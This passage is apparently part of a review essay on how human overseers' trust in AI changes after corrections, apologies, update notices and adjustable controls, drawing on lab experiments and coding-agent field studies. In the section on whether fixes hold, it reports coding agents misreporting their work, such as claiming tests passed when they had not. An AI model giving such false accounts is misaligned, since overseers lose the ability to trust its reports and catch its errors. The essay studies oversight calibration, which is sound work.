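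Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, used a model that really learned, retraining after every answer. They analysed results from 36 people, who trained it to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. A third of them only supplied labels, without seeing the model's predictions. Another third saw each prediction and judged whether it was right, and the rest also saw a chart of the factors behind it.

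Each participant did this for 20 cases with a model early in training and 20 with one late in training. The early model started at 50% to 55% accuracy and gained about 12 to 14 points. The late model was right about 80% of the time and hardly changed. People who saw explanations had less trust in deploying the early model than the other groups did, and they trusted the late model more than the early one. On a five-point scale, the change in trust from the early model to the late one was 0.7 points more positive among people who saw explanations than among those who only supplied labels.

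Trust in the explanation group therefore followed how good the model was, not how fast it was improving, which is what anyone deciding whether to deploy a model should want. But the two stages were separate tasks in random order, and the researchers had described them as two configurations of the system. Nobody rated the same model before and after teaching it, so Ghai and colleagues can't tell whether people overestimated how much their teaching had improved the model.

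The participants who only supplied labels are closer to an overseer who sends corrections and never looks at the results. Among them, those who knew nothing about AI had exceptionally high trust in the model, and Ghai and colleagues call this trust "blind". Overtrust after a correction would look like this, but only 11 of the 36 participants had no knowledge of AI, or about four per group. The finding is therefore too weak to establish anything, though it suggests what to test next.

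Explanations also led participants who were poor at judging incomes to agree more often with the model's wrong predictions. An overseer misled in this way may confirm a mistake that needed correcting, and the model will then learn from the confirmation. In the late stage, people's labels were right only 54% to 59% of the time, because they were given the cases where the model's predictions were least certain. Many of their corrections at that stage must therefore have been wrong.

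Expectations may also affect how well the teaching goes. An overseer who is sure that a few corrections will be enough might stop too soon and end up with a worse model, as well as too high an opinion of it. In *Human Expectations and Perceptions of Learning in Machine Teaching*, Mishra and Rzeszotarski (2023) studied non-experts' expectations, engagement and perceptions of the model's learning in a common classification task.

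### Expecting more from a model while rating it lower

The results for the weak email model look contradictory, because people who suggested words trusted it more than people who gave no feedback, but rated its accuracy lower.

The wording of the questions may be one explanation. For trust, participants rated the statement "I would trust this model to correctly categorize my boss's emails", which is about using the model later. People who had given feedback knew it would have been updated by then. For accuracy, they rated "The model is able to distinguish between hockey and baseball emails", which is about the model they had just reviewed. Choosing three useful words for each email may also have made the mistakes more memorable, because it takes more thought than reading a label. Redrawing boxes seems to have had the same effect with the face detector.

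Giving feedback can lower a person's estimate of the current model's accuracy and raise the improvement they expect. If *p* is the accuracy they perceive and *g* is the gain they expect, they expect the next version's accuracy to be *p* + *g*. This sum rises whenever feedback adds more to *g* than it takes from *p*.

In a hypothetical example, two people oversee a model that is right 75% of the time. The first only reviews its outputs, estimates its accuracy correctly and expects the next version to be right 77% of the time. The second corrects its mistakes, remembers those mistakes vividly and estimates its accuracy at 68%, but expects the corrections to add 12 points. The second overseer therefore rates the current model 7 points lower than the first does, but expects the next version to reach 80%, which is 3 points higher than the first expects.

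This could also explain why giving feedback raised trust in the weak email model, while fixing mistakes lowered trust in the face detector in Honeycutt and colleagues' 2020 experiment. The people sorting email rated their trust while the update was still to come. The people checking faces rated theirs after seeing supposedly updated outputs, and for many of them the detector had not improved. By then, they probably had less hope of improvement but still remembered the mistakes clearly. If this is right, trust should be highest between a correction and the first new outputs, then fall if nothing has improved. Neither experiment measured trust at both points, and the tasks differed in many other ways.

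The results for the strong email model fit this account fairly well. Giving feedback had no clear overall effect on trust in it, perhaps because people could see there was little left to improve. People who suggested words without seeing explanations trusted the model less than people who neither suggested words nor saw explanations. Smith-Renner and colleagues suggest that users may not want to give detailed feedback without knowing why the model needs it.

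Participants who could give feedback may also have trusted the weak model more because they had some control over it, regardless of its accuracy. Nearly all participants thought it was important to be able to give feedback, and those who could were less frustrated with the weak model.

An overseer with a low opinion of the present model can still overtrust the next one. If the update does nothing, the next hundred outputs will contain 25 mistakes. The overseer who estimated 68% and has a list of the model's mistakes will expect only 20, despite seeming the more sceptical of the two. The one who never corrected anything will expect 23.

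## Experiments on AI that admits errors, learns or can be adjusted

A chatbot that accepts a correction usually gives its user several signals at once. "You're right, I'll remember that" admits a mistake, implies that the system has learned from it and shows users that they have some influence. Any of these signals could raise an overseer's trust. The experiments on sorting email and checking faces more or less combined them, but other researchers have studied them separately.

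Most of that research set out to raise trust, because people often trust algorithms too little. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) describe their earlier experiments, in which people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes preferred a human forecaster, even when they recognised that the algorithm did better on average. They call this algorithm aversion. A rise in trust may therefore be an improvement, but it is often hard to tell, because many of the systems in this research were fictional and had no performance to measure.

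### A chatbot that corrects itself

Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, had 120 people spend about 15 minutes with a chatbot called Drew. After some small talk, Drew made a false claim: either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who can't fall asleep should stay in bed. More small talk followed. Participants then learned the truth from Drew itself, from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry or from a web page, depending on their group. They rated Drew at the end, on scales from one to seven:

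| Who corrected the claim | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise | Fall in belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 |

All three corrections worked about equally well on the false belief, but people trusted Drew more when it had corrected itself. The difference in trust could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.4 points, and the reported statistics imply that the analysis covered only 102 people.

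Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction was the only method that didn't damage Drew's credibility. The experiment can't quite show this, because nobody rated Drew before the false claim and no group talked to a version of Drew that made no mistake. Trust may have fallen in all three groups, but least in the self-correction group. Some participants in that group said their trust had not fully recovered.

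Part of the additional trust was reasonable. The self-correction group heard both a false claim and a sound explanation from Drew, while the others heard the false claim from Drew and the explanation from another source. A chatbot that catches its own mistakes is also safer to use than one that doesn't. But one participant took the correction to mean that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong", which was false. The researchers had scripted both the mistake and the correction, and Drew misinformed the next participant in the same way. The researchers didn't test Drew on further questions, so the ratings can't be compared with Drew's later accuracy.

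The result may not carry over to corrections by an overseer. Drew raised its own mistake without prompting, which makes it look able to find mistakes. A chatbot that agrees with a user who has found the mistake shows no such ability, and many models would have agreed even if the user had been wrong. In this respect the overseer is more like the participants who heard about the mistake from Dr. Kerry, and they trusted Drew less. However, Drew had no chance to respond to Dr. Kerry. The experiment had no group in which someone else objected and Drew then conceded, which would be the closest match to an accepted correction.

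Participants who had told Drew more about themselves changed their beliefs more when Drew corrected itself (the correlation was 0.38), but not when Dr. Kerry or the web page made the correction. A friendly relationship may therefore make people more willing to accept a chatbot's account of its own mistake, which helped here only because the account was true.

*Imperfectly Human* (Bluvstein, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments on typing errors in text chat. According to Sen and Lee's summary, agents that corrected their own errors seemed more humanlike and more capable than agents that made none. If people also trusted those agents more, the extra trust would be unwarranted, because a corrected message is no better than one that was right the first time.

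*Beyond Words* (2025) found a similar result with chatbots that seem to hesitate while typing. Users preferred a version that also edited its own text as it went, and the researchers suggest that it seemed more natural and trustworthy. Again, simulated editing does not make the answer more accurate.

People also care about how an apology is worded. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, showed 162 people conversations in which a user catches a chatbot making a sexist career suggestion, inventing a citation or getting a reservation time wrong. Participants then compared apologies in pairs and chose the one they preferred. Some apologies were rote ("I'm sorry"), some expressed sympathy for the harm and some explained how the mistake happened. Participants generally preferred explanations, but they favoured sympathy after the sexist suggestion and had no clear preference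 after the invented citation.

Every apology came with the same successful repair, so these preferences concern only the wording. They don't measure trust or show that anyone would rely more on a chatbot that apologises well. The preference for explanations is still a reason for caution. Ashktorab and colleagues wrote the explanations in their study, but a chatbot in use generates its own, and a plausible explanation of a mistake may be false.

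### Apologies, promises and update notices

Researchers use "trust repair" to mean attempts to win back trust after a failure. An experiment in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) is particularly useful because it compared an update notice with an apology and a promise while keeping the AI's accuracy the same for everyone.

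The 300 participants judged a simulated AI's labels for pictures of either shapes or animals. Half of the pictures were familiar, such as a circle or a cat, so people could easily see whether the AI was right. The rest were invented shapes or obscure animals such as the kakapo, on which people did no better than guessing. The AI correctly labelled 80% of the first ten pictures, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten.

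Before the last ten, most participants saw a message from the AI. It apologised, promised to do better, denied that it was to blame or reported a technical upgrade to its model. (A six-second pause followed the upgrade notice to make it more believable.) One group saw no message. The table shows how far each message raised or lowered final trust on a seven-point scale compared with no message, worked out from the differences that Pareek and colleagues report:

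| Message | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

Only the update notice clearly did better than no message. Pareek and colleagues also count the apology as effective, but it significantly outperformed only the denial. With 30 people in each group, the apology's advantage of about 0.3 points over no message could be due to chance. The promise had no visible effect. They cite earlier research in which people found promises to do better the least believable kind of message, so "It won't happen again" may be the least persuasive part of an apology like OpenClaw's.

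The short notice about an upgrade affected trust about as much as a 60-percentage-point change in the AI's accuracy. When accuracy fell from 80% to 20%, average trust fell by only 0.74 points among people judging shapes and 0.70 among those judging animals.

Whether this was overtrust depends on which part of the session it is compared with. Accuracy rose from 20% to 80% after the notice, so people were right to trust the AI more than they had in the middle of the session. But those who saw the notice ended up trusting it more than participants had at the start, when it was just as accurate. Someone who believes a new model has replaced a faulty one can reasonably ignore the faulty one's mistakes, but that would only bring trust back to its original level. One participant explained, "I assumed the updated model would produce more accurate judgements."

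Trust probably exceeded its original level only slightly, and that level may have been too low. A trust score can't show whether it was. Pareek and colleagues also recorded how often people agreed with the AI, but compared the messages by trust ratings, so it is unclear whether the notice changed what people did.

Honeycutt and colleagues, by contrast, found no detectable effect of believing in updates, probably because their detector's accuracy stayed the same, so people who expected an improvement didn't see one. In Pareek and colleagues' experiment, the AI failed badly, participants saw a notice that it had been upgraded, and it then did much better, which made the notice look true. Several participants said that the notice had persuaded them only in combination with the better performance. Neither experiment tested an upgrade notice followed by a few good outputs that were merely lucky,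 a situation that overseers of a fairly accurate model will often face.

In this experiment, denying the error reduced trust more than accepting the correction did, contrary to the suggestion that a model might lose more trust by accepting a correction than by refusing it. Participants knew that a rectangle was not a circle, and some thought the denial was an attempt to deceive them. A refusal may damage trust less when users are unsure who is right, but then they also can't tell whether an acceptance is sincere.

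Apologies may also lose their effect with repetition. Sen and Lee cite research on robots in which no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored trust after repeated failures. An overseer who has corrected the same mistake five times probably puts little faith in the sixth apology. The greater danger is that each new mistake looks different, and the model offers a new apology for it.

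### Records of improvement

Update notices only state that a system has improved. Some researchers have instead shown people figures that demonstrate improvement, to test whether this overcomes algorithm aversion. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) report seven preregistered studies in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*. They first report that one reason for the aversion was that people thought algorithms were worse than humans at learning from mistakes.

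People in Reich and colleagues' studies rated the algorithms' ability to learn above the middle of the scale, so they believed that software learns, though not as well as a person does. This is compatible with Smith-Renner and colleagues' finding that participants often expected a model to improve when it had nothing to learn from.

In one study, 300 people chose whether a psychologist or an algorithm should evaluate someone's personality, with a possible $1 bonus for picking the accurate one. Of those who knew nothing about the algorithm's record, 26.7% chose it. Of those who read that it had been right 80% of the time, 50.5% did. A third group read that it had been right 60% of the time in its first three months, 70% in its first six months and 80% in its first year, and 66.3% of them chose it.

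The last group's choice was defensible, though it can look like giving the algorithm credit for having once been worse. Suppose "first six months" includes the first three, and the number of cases was similar each month. To average 70% over those six months, the algorithm must have been right about 80% of the time in months four to six. It must then have been right about 90% of the time in the second half of the year. In that case, people who preferred it to an algorithm that was always right 80% of the time were choosing the better one.

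The last study avoids this ambiguity by giving separate figures for each year. It described an algorithm that chose art for an online gallery, which sold 55%, then 60%, then 65% of those choices, and compared it with an algorithm that had a flat record of 65%. On a scale from 0 (an art curator should choose) to 100 (the algorithm should), the average answer was 41 for the flat record and 48 for the rising one. People had some reason to expect the rise to continue, but they still leaned slightly towards the curator, so there is little sign of overtrust.

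Changing only an algorithm's label made people much more likely to choose it. Reich and colleagues asked 200 people whether they or an algorithm should estimate the quality of a piece of art. They chose the algorithm 43.6% of the time when it was called an "algorithm" and 66.7% of the time when it was called a "machine learning algorithm". Neither group saw a record of its past performance. The label describes how a system was built, but machine learning systems can be bad, so it was little evidence that this one would judge art well. Because the study involved no real algorithm, we can't use accuracy to judge whether 43.6% or 66.7% was closer to the right level of use.

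These were all descriptions. Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Watch Me Improve*, let people see the improvement happen. Their 452 participants played a call-centre manager who had to estimate the number of calls on a given day, using facts such as the weekday and recent sales. After eight practice rounds, they made a ninth estimate for a bonus, saw an advisor's estimate and could then revise their own. The advisor was either "Prediction Software" or a human "Industry Expert". Berger and colleagues measured reliance by how far people moved towards the advice:

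weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who estimates 5,000 calls, sees advice of 5,400 and settles on 5,100 has given the advice a weight of 25%. Some participants had watched the software improve during practice, some had watched it perform at a steady level and some had practised without it:

| Software during practice | Average error | Error in the eighth round | Weight of advice in the ninth round |
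|---|---|---|---|
| Not shown | – | – | 74.6% |
| Steady | 5.5% | 4.5% | 39.9% |
| Improving | 6.3% | 4.5% | 63.6% |

Seeing the steady software make mistakes greatly reduced people's reliance on it. The improving software made larger mistakes on average, starting with an error of 12%, yet people relied on it much more than on the steady software. People gave the same steady estimates a weight of 64.2% when they came from the human expert. This suggests people judged the software more harshly than the expert, although the difference was only marginally significant.

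A rough calculation shows what weights would have been sensible. In a pretest, people's own estimates were off by 5.5% on average. If a person's errors and the software's are independent, and neither tends to be too high or too low, the most accurate mixture of the two gives the software a weight of about

*s*² ÷ (*s*² + *e*²)

where *s* is the size of the person's typical error and *e* the size of the software's. The steady software had a typical error of 5.5%, so it deserved a weight of 50%. The improving software had reached 4.5%, so it deserved about 60%.

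By this standard, watching the improvement should have raised the weight by 10 points, but it raised it by almost 24. People overreacted, but they had started too low, so they ended up close to the right weight. If the improvement had been temporary, the software's whole record would have been a better guide. Its average error of 6.3% would justify a weight of only 43%, making 63.6% far too high. The participants had to guess whether the improvement would last, because the researchers had drawn the learning curve in advance to resemble that of real machine learning systems.

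The people who had practised without the software gave it the most weight of all, having never seen it make a mistake. The software's improvement reduced the loss of trust but didn't raise reliance above this initial level. Seeing a language model accept a correction might have the same effect on an overseer who begins with high trust in it.

None of these participants had taught the algorithm anything. Sun and Cryder, in a poster titled *To Err is Human, To Correct is Algorithmic*, come a little closer to that situation by studying algorithms and people that had corrected their own mistakes. In their first study, 302 people read about an algorithm and a human doing the same task and chose one of them for later work. When neither had made a mistake, 28% chose the algorithm. When the algorithm had made mistakes and corrected them, 33% chose it, not a significant change. When the human had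 made mistakes and corrected them, 56% chose the algorithm, so people evidently forgave the algorithm more readily than the human.

Sun and Cryder repeated the study with 761 people and six different tasks. The odds of choosing the algorithm were about 1.6 times as high when it had made and corrected mistakes as when neither party had made any. Of all the findings on signs of learning, this looks most like overtrust, since a record without mistakes should count for more than one with corrected mistakes. But the scenarios were hypothetical, and some people may have assumed that an algorithm without mistakes had faced easier cases.

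In their third study, 476 participants did a real task, predicting people's incomes, with a bonus for accuracy. Seeing the algorithm make mistakes made them less willing to use it. When both the participants and the algorithm could learn from their mistakes, trust in the algorithm recovered. The algorithm outperformed the participants in every condition, so those who returned to it made the better choice.

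### Small adjustments

Correcting a system also gives people some control over it, and control can make them more willing to use a system that learns nothing. Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to predict how high-school students had scored on a maths test, in percentiles, from nine facts about each student. They could rely on themselves or use a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some could use the model only as it was, while others could adjust its forecasts within limits. The table shows how many chose the model in the first study, which had 288 participants, and the second, which had 816:

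| Changes allowed to the model's forecasts | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Up to 10 percentiles on each | 76% | 71% |
| Up to 5 percentiles on each | – | 71% |
| Up to 2 percentiles on each | – | 68% |
| Any amount on half of them | 73% | – |

The amount of control hardly mattered. Even someone who always adjusted by two percentiles in the right direction could reduce the average error only from 17.5 to 15.5, yet this option raised the share who used the model by 21 points. The effect also has little to do with what people believe about machines, because in a further study the option to adjust a forecast by up to five percentiles increased use of another person's forecasts (from 21% to 41%) about as much as use of an algorithm's (from 46% to 69%).

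Dietvorst and colleagues were trying to reduce undertrust, and they succeeded. The increase in use was clearly good in this task. The model was better than most people, so participants who could adjust it made more accurate predictions and earned larger bonuses, even though their adjustments often made individual forecasts worse.

Their third study shows that being able to adjust a model can also change people's opinion of it. The 818 participants first made ten forecasts with the same model, which only some of them could adjust. Those who could adjust it had more confidence in the model relative to themselves, and estimated its error more favourably relative to their own. When participants then chose a method for ten more forecasts, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the model chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who hadn't.

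The model was the same for everyone, so its performance can't explain the difference. But the people who couldn't adjust it had not made any forecasts of their own. They may have overestimated themselves because nothing had shown them how hard the task was, and Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that this could have contributed. The higher opinion of the model was probably more accurate, since in the second round people who used the unchanged model were off by 18.2 percentiles on average, and those who relied on themselves were off by 24.5.

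These results support the idea that having some control over the weak email model was part of the reason Smith-Renner and colleagues' participants trusted it more. In the forecasting studies, nobody told people that the model would learn from their adjustments, so control must be able to make people use a model more even when they don't expect it to improve.

The same mechanism could do harm where the overseer is better than the system at spotting its mistakes. Suppose an assistant drafts a financial report, and a manager who would normally check the figures spends ten minutes improving the wording. The edits improve the report, but they may also make the manager feel that it is under control and skip the more important check of the figures. Dietvorst and colleagues didn't test a case like this, but they note that results may differ when people have important information that the algorithm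 lacks. That information is often why an organisation wants a human overseer.

People may also start out relying more on language models than on forecasting models. Only a third to a half of the participants in the forecasting studies used the model when they couldn't change it, whereas Jones and colleagues found that most people followed a language model from the first conversation. Methods for reducing undertrust are much less useful for people who already follow most of a system's advice.

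### Controls that do nothing

The most worrying controls are those that have no effect. *The Illusion of Control* reports an interview study and an online study of settings that supposedly let people decide what their social media feed shows first. Viewers were more satisfied with their feed when it had such settings, whether or not the settings worked. The researchers call the ineffective settings placebos.

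The satisfaction that came from non-working settings was unwarranted, because those settings hadn't improved the feed. But satisfaction isn't the same as trust, since people can enjoy having a button without believing that the posts are more accurate or that the next batch will suit them better.

The effect may also be weaker than the original research reported. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller one in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* gives further reason for doubt. In its 17 experiments with 10,825 people, choosing between identical options, such as lottery tickets, rarely made people feel more likely to get the result they wanted, although psychologists had long thought it did. An overseer who knows that a correction has no effect is therefore unlikely to expect better results just from having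 made it.

Overseers usually don't know this, however, and with many AI systems, as with a feed, it is hard to judge whether a setting has changed anything. The people in *The Illusion of Control* often took responsibility when the feed didn't match their expectations, whether or not the settings worked. An overseer whose corrections disappear at the end of each session could make the same mistake. When the old error comes back, the overseer may conclude that the instruction was badly worded, write a clearer one and receive another polite acceptance, without suspecting that the system doesn't save corrections.

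## Evidence from AI systems in daily use

Most of the experiments on corrections lasted less than an hour, but at work people may correct the same system every day for months. The best records come from coding agents, which write and run code on a developer's instructions. Developers correct these agents often and can test the results. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts.

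Logs like these show how much people rely on an agent over time, but rarely why. If a developer checks an agent's work less in June than in January, they may have been reassured by seeing it accept dozens of corrections. But they have probably also learned to give better instructions, switched to a better model and taken on more work. No field study so far has separated the effect of accepted corrections from the effects of these other changes.

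### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Claude Code used to ask for approval before each action unless the user turned on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Their greater use of automatic approval may therefore not mean that they oversaw the agent less.

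People can approve fewer steps individually and also interrupt the agent more often, because interrupting is another way to catch the same mistakes. Someone who approves each step can refuse a bad command before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt. Someone who lets the agent run has to watch for mistakes and stop the agent when they see one. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction.

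This change of method probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Automatic approval went from 20% to 40% of sessions, while the overall interruption rate rose from 5% to 9%. If the change of method were the only cause, people would have to interrupt at a fixed rate of 21% when approval is automatic and 1% when it isn't. A gap that wide seems unlikely. Experienced users may also watch more closely or set harder tasks, and Anthropic mentions both possibilities.

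The comparison is also partly between different people. The study covered users who had signed up in the previous five months, and only very keen users reach 750 sessions in that time. These users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

Anthropic's staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3 times between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Given this improvement, intervening less was reasonable, but these figures can't establish whether staff cut back by the right amount.

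Users may lose little protection by giving up step-by-step approval, because it seems to stop few dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests to run a command or take other actions, but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Approving 97% could be sensible if nearly all the actions are safe. To test this, an outside firm replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command while 1,053 paid testers were working with the agent. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, whereas an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

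Anthropic was making the case for its own automated check, and the testers had no projects of their own to lose. People who click through quickly may also see more requests, which would exaggerate the decline. Still, the decline happened within single sessions, too fast for better models to explain it. Repetition alone may be enough to make people check less. (Since August 2026, new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have used the automated check by default, so automatic approval in later logs says less about what users chose.)

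### Reviewers who approve more with experience

Agents often submit their work as a pull request, a proposed change that someone can review before merging it into a project's code. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines.

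This is the closest field evidence that people check an agent less as they get used to it. The change tracked reviewers' experience rather than the date, which makes better models a less likely explanation. Approval of human pull requests fell in the same projects over the same period. The agents' pull requests didn't get smaller either, but size is a poor measure of quality, and reviewers may have learned which tasks to give an agent. Reviews also took much longer to arrive, so growing workload may have contributed, according to the study.

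*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice, with mixed results. One developer recalled using the tools "a lot more cautiously with a lot more fact checking" six months earlier, while others described a growing burden of checking. Overall, developers who answered both surveys had shifted towards verification.

In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), 36% of respondents agreed that they often trust their tools more than themselves, and heavier users were more likely to agree. Worry about relying on AI too much was equally common at every level of use. Heavier use may not have caused the higher trust, since people who already trust agents may use them more. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) followed students as they used GitHub Copilot for ten days, and their average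 trust rose. Many said their trust grew because they had seen Copilot produce correct code, and wrong suggestions were one of the main reasons students lost trust.

### Review under load

People can also check less without trusting more. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told them to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests, and they roughly did so within ten months. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

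| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer kept writing comments in about three reviews a month, while their approvals without comments doubled. If reviewers can manage only a fixed number of careful reviews and their load doubles, the share reviewed carefully should halve, from 39% to about 20%. The actual share fell to 21%. Lack of time alone would therefore produce about the same decline, even if nobody's opinion of AI had changed.

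Reviewers didn't seem to check AI's work less carefully either. After the target was set, pull requests labelled as AI-authored received about 9% more human comments than others of similar size by the same developer in the same month, and were no less likely to be reviewed by a human. But by the end, about 90% of pull requests had that label, so there was little other work to compare them with.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found something similar in public AI research projects. Human review was less common for AI pull requests, typically by 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line on every kind of pull request, including those with no sign of AI.

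Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Of those asked, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 56% said they put more effort into checking that a change addressed the right problem. A drop in review comments may therefore partly reflect a change in what developers check, rather than less checking. However, developers in the accompanying interviews also described fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews.

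At the company in He and colleagues' study, the share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, and bug fixes didn't become unusually common after AI-authored changes. This is some evidence that the thinner review did no sudden harm, but these measures miss undiscovered defects and code that is hard to maintain.

### Whether the fixes hold

Checking less is reasonable if an agent's repairs usually work. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions for problems revealed by a developer's objection and found 16,118. In 22.6% of these problems, the agent had misreported its work, for example by saying that tests had passed when they hadn't. This is a share of the complaints, so it doesn't measure how often a claim of success is false.

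The logs show a problem being resolved in only 9.3% of cases. The other problems may or may not have persisted, since satisfied developers often move on. Where the logs do show a resolution, the agent fixed the problem without prompting in only 3% of cases and after the developer objected in 91.5%.

Correcting a problem is also a poor reason to check the next session less closely. The next session on the same project had a problem 51.9% of the time after a session with a problem, compared with 33.6% after a session without one. Each type of problem also tended to recur. Some projects are harder than others, which probably explains part of this, but developers still have reason to expect more problems after a bad session. Problems became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, which gave developers some reason to check less. However, misreporting made up a growing share of the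 remaining problems, so there is still reason to check claims of success in particular.

An agent's own earlier work can make a correction harder. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) gives agents many rounds of instructions on the same program. When agents failed a round that asked for a correction, 73.5% of the time they could complete the same round if they started from a correct version of the program. A developer who has seen an agent fix a bug in a fresh project may therefore overestimate how well it will make corrections after it has spent hours changing the code.

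Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, tracked agents' pull requests after people merged them into popular open-source projects, using data from December 2024 to July 2025. Within 30 days of merging, 4.5% needed a fix that the researchers could verify. When agents and humans were compared over the same dates, the rates were 3.7% for agents and 2.3% for humans. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests. Of the fixes to agents' work, 69.6% came from the same agent that wrote the original pull request.

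Their most relevant finding concerns changes that took many rounds of work. When two agent pull requests in the same project touched the same number of files, the one with ten times as many commits (saved sets of edits) had 6.1 times the odds of needing a later fix. Ten times as much review activity was associated with 2.4 times the odds. An agent can make many commits without human input, so commits aren't a count of corrections, and difficult changes need more commits and more review. Even so, a reviewer who has watched an agent accept repeated corrections to the same change has reason to check the result more carefully.

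It isn't clear that agents' code is worse than people's. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs to the changes that caused them and found that agents' pull requests introduced bugs about as often as human ones, and in many cases less often. It identified bug fixes from keywords such as "crash", which is cruder than checking each possible fix, as Takerngsaksiri and colleagues did. In their data, more than 95% of agents' merged changes had no verified fix within a month. That figure leaves out bugs nobody had noticed, but with so few verified fixes, a reviewer who approves nearly everything isn't necessarily overtrusting the agent.

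The case for overtrust looks stronger on security. Baumann and colleagues found that developers kept 65.0% of an agent's code when it wrote over 99% of a project's code, compared with 55.9% when they shared the writing. An automated scanner found 0.47 new security problems per thousand lines in the agent-written code, 0.15 in the shared code and 0.12 in code that people wrote alone. Developers may have kept more of the agent's code because it was better or because they checked it less closely. The higher rate of security problems suggests less scrutiny, although the projects may have differed in other ways.

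### Perceived and actual speed

Developers can also misjudge how much AI helps them, even in work they know well. In early 2025, the research institute METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on tasks that experienced open-source developers had chosen from their own projects. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers estimated afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%. This finding concerns speed rather than accuracy, and the trial didn't test the effect of corrections.

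METR (2026) thinks AI probably speeds developers up now, rather than slowing them down as it did in the original trial. In a later experiment with 57 developers, tasks took 18% less time with AI for those who had been in the original trial and 4% less for new recruits. Both estimates are compatible with no effect. They probably understate the speedup, because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks for the same reason. METR still warns that developers' own estimates of the speedup can be quite unreliable. A developer's sense that an agent has improved since the last correction deserves the same caution.

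### Outside software

Clinical decision support would be a useful comparison, but no published study seems to follow clinicians across an update to the model they use. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people three times about using AI for general problem-solving. It suggests that they may have come to over-rely on AI for complex technical tasks, trusting it beyond what they could verify. It didn't follow them across a model update either, so it can't show whether apparent improvement in the model contributed to this.

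Developers can also run the code to see whether it works, an advantage many other overseers lack. Anthropic points out that checking an agent's output in law, medicine and finance may take significant effort. Misplaced confidence could last much longer in medicine, where a doctor may wait months for the outcome that shows an updated diagnostic aid was wrong, than in software, where the next failed test may reveal a bad fix.

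## Ways to check a revision and calibrate trust in it

A developer whose coding agent has accepted a correction can rerun the tests, but most other overseers have to build a test. The test should show how much the model has improved and whether their opinion of it has risen by more than that. The statistics below are standard, but the procedure as a whole is only a proposal. No published experiment seems to have tested whether following it leaves overseers better calibrated.

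### Testing a revision step by step

1. Before the revision, write down how many of the next 100 ordinary cases the model will get right. After the model accepts the correction, write down a new estimate before looking at any new outputs.
2. Collect fresh cases and work out the right answers. Draw one group at random from ordinary work and choose another that resembles the corrected fault.
3. Run the old and new versions on the same cases. Ask someone who doesn't know which version produced which output to grade them.
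4. Count the errors the new version fixes and the errors it introduces, separately for each group.
5. On a copy of the system, send some right corrections and some deliberately wrong ones, and count how many of each the model accepts.
6. Check less only if the results justify it, and keep checking a random sample afterwards.

The estimates come first because people find it hard to recall what they expected once they know the result. The estimates also provide the two perceived figures in the formula for excess perceived improvement.

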